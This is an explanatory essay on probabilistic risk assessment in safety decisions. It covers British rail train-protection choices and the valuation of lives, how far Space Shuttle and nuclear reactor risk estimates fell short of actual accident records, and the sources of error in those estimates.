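British Rail's £2 million value came from experts' judgments about factors such as dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Researchers later found much less support for a premium among the public. In 1994 they asked London Underground passengers whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Two thirds disagreed, and only 20 percent agreed.

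The Ladbroke Grove crash changed people's answers surprisingly little. In a 1998 survey, 20 percent thought the chance of large accidents was a reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. When researchers repeated the survey after the crash, with more regular rail users, 23 percent did. In 2003 RSSB abandoned the higher value and adopted the road value for all railway deaths.

These surveys were small, and other evidence conflicts with their findings. After a 2008 collision killed 25 people at Chatsworth, California, Congress ordered American railroads to install a system like ATP. The government estimated the system's safety benefits at 5 percent of its cost. By 2009 Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had each fitted ATP to at least 90 percent of their track, compared with about 4 percent in the United Kingdom. Legislators may value preventing large accidents more highly than survey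 respondents do, or may be responding to news coverage and the fear of blame.

A price per death also leaves out public trust. If passengers believe that the railway has knowingly accepted preventable crashes, some may stop using it, and everyone else may doubt its other decisions. The 1994 figures did not include this effect, which is hard to estimate. Concern for public trust probably helps to explain why TPWS had wide support from passengers and the industry despite its cost, but passengers interviewed in London were shocked to learn that taxpayers would pay £10 million for each death it prevented, according to BBC (2003).

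### Red signals since 2003

Evans found no fatal ATP-preventable accident between the installation of TPWS and early 2012, and none followed on the main lines for another 12 years. RSSB modeled the risk from collisions after trains pass red signals as 0.55 deaths a year, according to the magazine RAIL. At about four deaths per fatal accident, that is one fatal collision every seven years. At that rate, the chance of going 21 years without one would be only about 6 percent, so the model probably overstated the risk.

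The long run ended on October 21, 2024, when two trains collided head-on at Talerddig in Wales and one passenger died. According to the *Annual Report for 2025* from RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators, one train failed to stop in a passing loop and entered the single-track line. It was approaching too fast for the slippery rails, and the equipment that drops sand to improve grip did not work. The line already had in-cab signaling with full train protection. ATP can apply the brakes but cannot make the wheels grip, so the assumption that it would prevent nearly all such accidents was somewhat optimistic.

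RSSB counted 288 cases of drivers passing red signals on the main lines in the year to March 2024 and rated 71 of them as potentially significant or severe. TPWS covers about 40 percent of the network, mainly high-risk places such as junctions.

Some supporters of the 1995 decision see this record as proof that the method worked, because refusing ATP led the railway to a simpler system that prevented almost all fatal collisions. The record supports looking for alternatives before paying for the most complete protection. It is weaker evidence for the calculation, which had greatly underestimated the cost of TPWS. The railway also took eight years after the decision to finish installing TPWS, and both crashes happened in that time. Deciding in 1995 to fit ATP might not have prevented them, since a national installation would have taken years and the Southall express had ATP that nobody had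 switched on.

### Safety decisions and in-cab signaling today

Railway companies still use the method. According to RSSB, they multiply a safety measure's expected reduction in risk by the value of preventing a fatality, and they must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the result. RSSB's guidance, *Taking Safe Decisions*, sets out the wider process, and a spreadsheet tool does the calculation.

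ORR found in a 2025 review that companies do not apply the test consistently. A year later, it reported that RSSB had since launched an online course and updated its guidance and tool. Clearer instructions should reduce the differences between companies, but they cannot settle how large a disproportion counts as gross.

RSSB itself warns that the case for preventing rare disasters often looks weak under conventional cost-benefit analysis. It says analysts tend to assess one part of the railway at a time and overlook the risk to the whole system. It recommends that they also count gains in performance and efficiency, which makes many projects look better. These gains are real, but counting them does not change how much a project improves safety.

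The long-term replacement for TPWS is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows the permitted speed on a screen in the cab and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. Safety alone has never justified its cost. In 2003 planners estimated that it would cost £3.7 billion and bring £7.5 billion in benefits over 40 years, according to Hansard (2003). They expected it to save 56 lives by reducing the number of trains that pass red signals and another 99 by attracting travelers from the roads, according to a Hansard (2003) answer later that month. Even valued at £3.46 million each, the 155 lives make up only about 7 percent of the benefits.

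Timing also affects the cost. British Rail's ATP was expensive because it was added to signals that still worked. Network Rail, which now owns the tracks, mostly plans to install ETCS when old signals need replacing, so it would spend part of the money anyway. But signals last 30 to 40 years, and RSSB describes a transition of at least 30 years that is not fully funded. The joint inquiry had intended TPWS to fill the gap for no more than ten years, according to ORR's *Signalling system evolution and historical context*.

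RSSB therefore wants the industry to rank lines by how soon ETCS will reach them before it pays for improvements to TPWS. Suppose an improvement costs £1 million and prevents 0.02 deaths a year. If ETCS arrives in five years, it prevents 0.1 deaths, at £10 million per death. If ETCS is 30 years away, it prevents 0.6 deaths, at about £1.7 million per death, which is below today's official value.

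## How accurate the estimates have been

The railway example assumed 0.02 deaths a year, or one death in 50 years. Like most estimates behind risk-informed decisions, this one can't be checked by waiting to see what happens. Researchers have instead compared estimates with actual accidents, compared separate analyses of the same equipment, and studied near misses. They have often found the estimates too low, especially for new technology.

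### The Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates within NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

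The managers' estimate conflicted with the record of similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman guessed that a mature design might fail once in 50 launches, and that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials treated a goal as a measurement when they answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

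Managers also took past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a depth of one-third of the seal's radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three before a seal failed on Challenger. Feynman later objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that engineers did not understand them.

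NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The program flew 135 missions in all and lost 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights was about 39 percent by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. The table includes several other predictions collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

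| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, around 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA engineers, around 1986 | About 1 in 100 |
| Full PRA, 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| Full PRA, 2006 | 1 in 67 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 |

Two losses in 135 flights are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 550. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure and makes Wiggins's very unlikely, but it is compatible with all the other estimates.

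In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues give a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 around the average of 1 in 85, and note that this agrees well with the Shuttle's record. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model. They also modeled the Shuttle as NASA had improved it after Columbia, whereas the record includes flights of every earlier version.

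*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the same model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been, given what NASA had since learned. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights and fell sharply only after accidents had revealed its causes. It also rose at times, as when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a federal directive. Far more debris then struck the Shuttle, and the total risk went up by about 80 percent.

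The news site collectSPACE reported a retrospective risk of 1 in 10 per flight for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. By that estimate, even the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of ten. The figure may be too high because it was estimated in hindsight. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of the first 24 flights all returning safely, as they did, would have been only about 8 percent.

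### Reactors and the accident record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. Because the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure.

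Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 percent. The record is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000. With some 440 reactors running worldwide, a rate of 1 in 5,000 means a core melt about every 11 years, while 1 in 20,000 means one about every 45 years.

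How accurate the estimates look also depends on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one event or three. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) therefore gives a total of three to five meltdowns, where an estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies about one. Counting the Fukushima reactors separately overstates the evidence, since a single tsunami disabled all three. But a PRA that models one reactor at a time leaves out the possibility that one cause melts several.

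The American record alone is even less informative. *Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) counts one core damage event, Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years, a rate of 260 per million reactor-years with a 90 percent range from 14 to 780. The PRAs for 61 American reactors averaged 47 per million. At that average rate, the chance of at least one event over those reactor-years was about 1 in 6, so the accident neither confirms nor refutes the PRAs.

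After Fukushima, critics complained that PRA estimates of accident rates were far below the actual rate, and that no PRA had predicted what happened there. Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, started a project to answer them (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*).

Apostolakis's main reply was that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Four American presidents were assassinated in 211 years, a yearly risk of 1.9 percent, but few people would take that as the risk a modern president faces. An astronaut would likewise view one failure in five earlier missions differently if it had happened on the first mission rather than the fifth. American reactors changed after Three Mile Island, with better operator training and more reliable equipment, and again after Fukushima. Apostolakis added that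 PRAs use current knowledge to assess possibilities, not to "predict" the future.

The reply is right about averaging old and new plants together, but it does not show that today's estimates are accurate. Repairs after an accident mainly address the causes of that accident. Benjamin and colleagues point out that two of the three accidents had causes that analysts had left out. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and those at Chernobyl took harmful actions that no risk analysis then covered. The claim that PRAs do not predict is also hard to reconcile with the numerical limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

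PRA has been better at finding weaknesses than at calculating total risk. Four years before Three Mile Island, the Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and the accident involved both. Robert Bernero of the NRC said in 1983 that the nuclear community had concentrated on safety goals "at the expense of valid risk management applications", which had anticipated an accident of that type.

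### Allowing for undiscovered risks

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the amount of risk that analysts typically miss. They took the retrospective Shuttle model and lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of failure that destroyed Challenger and Columbia to their late-program values, as if nobody had yet learned how likely those failures were. By this estimate, the total risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown.

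In early launches of other rockets, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta the two were about equal, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor. In each program the total chance of losing a vehicle halved after roughly 40 flights.

The three authors therefore recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. For a cautious design built without much time pressure, the margin should about equal the calculated risk. For new technology built on a tight schedule, it should be about four times the calculated risk, and in extreme cases up to nine times. The margin can drop to zero once the system has flown at least 125 times and its risk has leveled off.

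Adding this margin would make NASA's limits much harder to meet. To stay within 1 in 270 for a space station mission, a company with a new capsule and a margin of four times the calculated risk would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 1,350. The multipliers are crude because they come mostly from a handful of rockets, and managers under schedule pressure may not want to admit that their program belongs in a worse category. But leaving out the margin means assuming that analysts have found every risk, and Delta was the only one of these early programs where they came close.

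### Separate analyses of the same equipment

Estimates can also be tested without waiting for accidents, by asking several teams to analyze the same plant. In the European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams used their own methods to assess an ammonia storage plant with refrigerated and pressurized tanks. Ammonia is toxic, so they had to estimate both how often a tank or pipe would leak and how far a dangerous cloud would spread. Their estimates for the same kinds of accident differed by orders of magnitude because they used different failure data, accident definitions and modeling assumptions. With differences that large, one team could find that the plant meets a fixed risk limit while another finds that it doesn't.

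Feynman found an even wider spread for the Shuttle's main engine. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman estimated that each engine had at least a 1 in 500 chance of an unexpected serious failure on each mission. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more in the next 250,000 seconds, and an engine runs for about 500 seconds on each mission.

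In the early 1990s, American plant owners submitted risk studies to the NRC. In *Failing the Grade* (2000), David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the studies for reactors that were near copies of each other. Two of them, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, were built from the same blueprints, and each has a Room 3101 full of electrical equipment. According to the studies, a flood in that room was one-tenth as likely to damage the core at Wolf Creek as at Callaway. A small pipe break was the fifth most likely cause of core damage at Callaway but the eighteenth at Wolf Creek.

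The first risk estimate for Watts Bar, in Tennessee, was about 13 times the estimate for Sequoyah, a plant with the same design and owner. After recalculation the ratio fell to two. The estimate for Indian Point 3, in New York, was 27 percent higher than the one for its neighbor, Indian Point 2. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in any PRA, so it is weak evidence that one plant is riskier than the other.

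Apostolakis draws a different lesson from Indian Point, where early PRAs showed that the main risks can differ even between sister units. Plants built from identical blueprints may have different procedures, repairs and training. But real differences between plants probably don't explain a ratio that drops from 13 to 2 when someone redoes the calculation. Owners defined core damage differently, and in 2000 the NRC had no standard for PRAs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has since issued one that requires review by independent experts. A standard should make estimates more consistent, although analysts who follow the same rules can still overlook the same risks.

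### Near misses

The NRC's accident sequence precursor program, which dates from 1979, uses near misses to learn about accidents that are too rare to count. Analysts model an actual event in a PRA by entering the failed equipment as failed and leaving the remaining safeguards at their normal failure probabilities. They then calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core, and classify it as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million. The program produced the estimate of 6 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse.

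Adding up these probabilities gives a rough check on core damage frequency. If 100 reactors run for ten years and have 30 precursors at 1 in 100,000 and three at 1 in 1,000, the probabilities sum to 0.0033. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives about 3 core damage events per million reactor-years. The three most serious precursors account for about 90 percent of the total, and adding one like Davis-Besse would nearly triple it. A 1996 paper by Johnson and Rasmuson, cited in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), developed a more formal version that combines precursors with other evidence.

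Near misses provide only a partly independent check on the estimates, because the probabilities for the remaining safeguards come from the same kind of model. They are more useful for showing what the models leave out. The 2020 windstorm at Duane Arnold, for example, combined two problems that the NRC's models had not considered together.

Lochbaum cites a study of 20 operating events by the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, which used similar methods. Human performance accounted for over 90 percent of the events' importance on average, compared with 5 to 8 percent of the risk in ordinary PRAs. Most of the human factors that mattered were missing from the PRAs. These figures are not directly comparable, because researchers study events in which something has gone wrong, often through human error. Even so, a gap that wide suggests the PRAs gave too little weight to people's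 mistakes.

### Where the errors come from

Errors in failure data are the easiest to correct. When Hamlin and colleagues updated the Shuttle model, new data doubled the estimated chance that its auxiliary power units would fail together. Records from landings and simulators cut the estimated chance of a fatal crew error during the return to Earth by about a quarter. Data errors become much larger when equipment works in conditions nobody has measured, as at Anacortes, or when it wears out. Lochbaum objected that most PRAs assume a constant failure rate, although a corroded pipe burst at a Virginia nuclear plant in 1986 and killed four workers.

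Human behavior is harder to estimate because it depends on the situation. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method in which a continuous shortage of time makes errors five times as likely, so a figure from calm conditions can be badly wrong in an emergency, as it was for 737 MAX pilots. Analysts may also assume actions that are impossible. In a study of the Susquehanna plant, the NRC assumed that workers would act as soon as the pool holding used fuel reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit, but the plant had no instruments to show them the temperature. Lochbaum estimated that this assumption made the calculated risk at least 10 times too low.

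Common-cause failures can also link the safeguards to the event that starts an accident. At Fukushima, for example, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that core damage frequency is biased low because the calculation cannot account for such links.

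The effect can be large. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its generators fail one time in 1,000, multiplying the two gives an estimate of one blackout in 20,000 years. If a flood that disables both outside power and the generators also strikes once in 1,000 years, blackouts are about 21 times as common as that estimate.

Omitted hazards can cause the largest errors, because leaving a hazard out of the model is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was one such hazard. Orbital debris was another until 2003, when NASA first included it in a Shuttle risk assessment. According to *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, debris accounted for about half of the total risk. Earlier analysts had attributed most of the danger to the first nine minutes of flight.

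Design errors are a similar gap. American nuclear plants reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day, according to an NRC office's count cited by Lochbaum. When the NRC's chairman asked about design errors in 1999, its research director, Ashok Thadani, acknowledged that PRAs did not cover them and said, "It's not really a random issue." A particular plant either has the flaw or does not. In 2003 Apostolakis offered a partial answer, citing an NRC study that found only 1 percent of the design violations reported in 1998 had any safety significance. If the same share applied to the 3,540 design errors, three or four a year across the industry would still have been significant.

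### Comparing options

Many practitioners accept that the totals are unreliable and argue that PRA is better for making comparisons. In 2009 NASA and the NRC held a workshop on using PRA during system design. Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu report in *PRA In Design* that participants valued PRA as a "level playing field" for judging which risks matter most.

An error that changes the risks of all the options by the same factor doesn't affect their ranking, but it can change the result of a cost-benefit test, which depends on the absolute figures. Suppose that two maintenance plans for the same pumps have calculated risks of 2 and 4 core damage events per million reactor-years. If the pumps actually fail three times as often as the analysts think, the risks are 6 and 12, and the first plan still has half the risk of the second. But it now prevents 6 events per million reactor-years instead of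 2. If it costs more than the second plan, the extra money buys three times as much safety as the analysts calculated, so an owner who rejected it as too expensive may have been wrong.

Even the ranking of options can be wrong when the errors affect them differently. Suppose a rocket with a long record has a calculated risk of 1 in 200 and a new one has 1 in 400. If the old rocket's figure is accurate but the new one has undiscovered risks four times as large as its known ones, the new rocket's true risk is 1 in 80, and the old rocket is much safer. An engineer comparing a familiar design with a novel one has to allow for such undiscovered risks.

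Rankings within one model can also change. Debris during launch fell from the largest single Shuttle risk in the 2006 PRA to third in 2009, after engineers reduced the danger from foam and gave crews ways to inspect and repair the heat protection. The order had also changed in 2003, when analysts added orbital debris, which earlier analysts had left out. Shuttle analysts used these rankings to find and reduce real dangers, so Lochbaum went too far when he argued from Callaway and Wolf Creek that PRAs gave no meaningful picture even of the relative risks within a plant. But the two plants do show that a low rank is poor evidence that a risk is small.

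The workshop's participants noted that analysts cannot directly check a very low accident frequency but could check how often combinations of failures occur. If a PRA implied that two particular pumps would fail together once in 500 reactor-years, the 95 American reactors should have about two such failures in ten years. Ten such failures would show that the model was wrong long before any core melted. Fleming's 2003 review for the NRC recommended a program to validate PRA results. Six years later, the workshop found that engineers seldom checked combinations of failures.

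### The NRC's study of a whole site

Lochbaum also complained that PRAs covered only damage to the reactor core and ignored used fuel, which can release radioactive material too. In September 2011, six months after Fukushima, the NRC's commissioners directed their staff to study an entire site with two pressurized water reactors. The study covers fires, earthquakes, high winds and accidents involving both reactors, as well as fuel in pools and dry storage casks. It also estimates each accident's effects on public health. The NRC's last studies to do so were more than 30 years old.

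A volume of the *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, deals with faults inside the plant while a reactor is shut down or at low power. Earlier PRAs often left out these periods, although a French study had shown that they matter. The volume gives the calculated risk for the plant as it was in 2012, and again with the portable pumps and other backup equipment that American plants added after Fukushima.

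The analysts needed the second calculation because the plant had changed while they were working. They warn that limits on time, resources and plant information forced them to simplify some parts of the study and leave others incomplete. The NRC does not endorse all the methods for regulatory use and will not base any decision about the plant on these reports alone.
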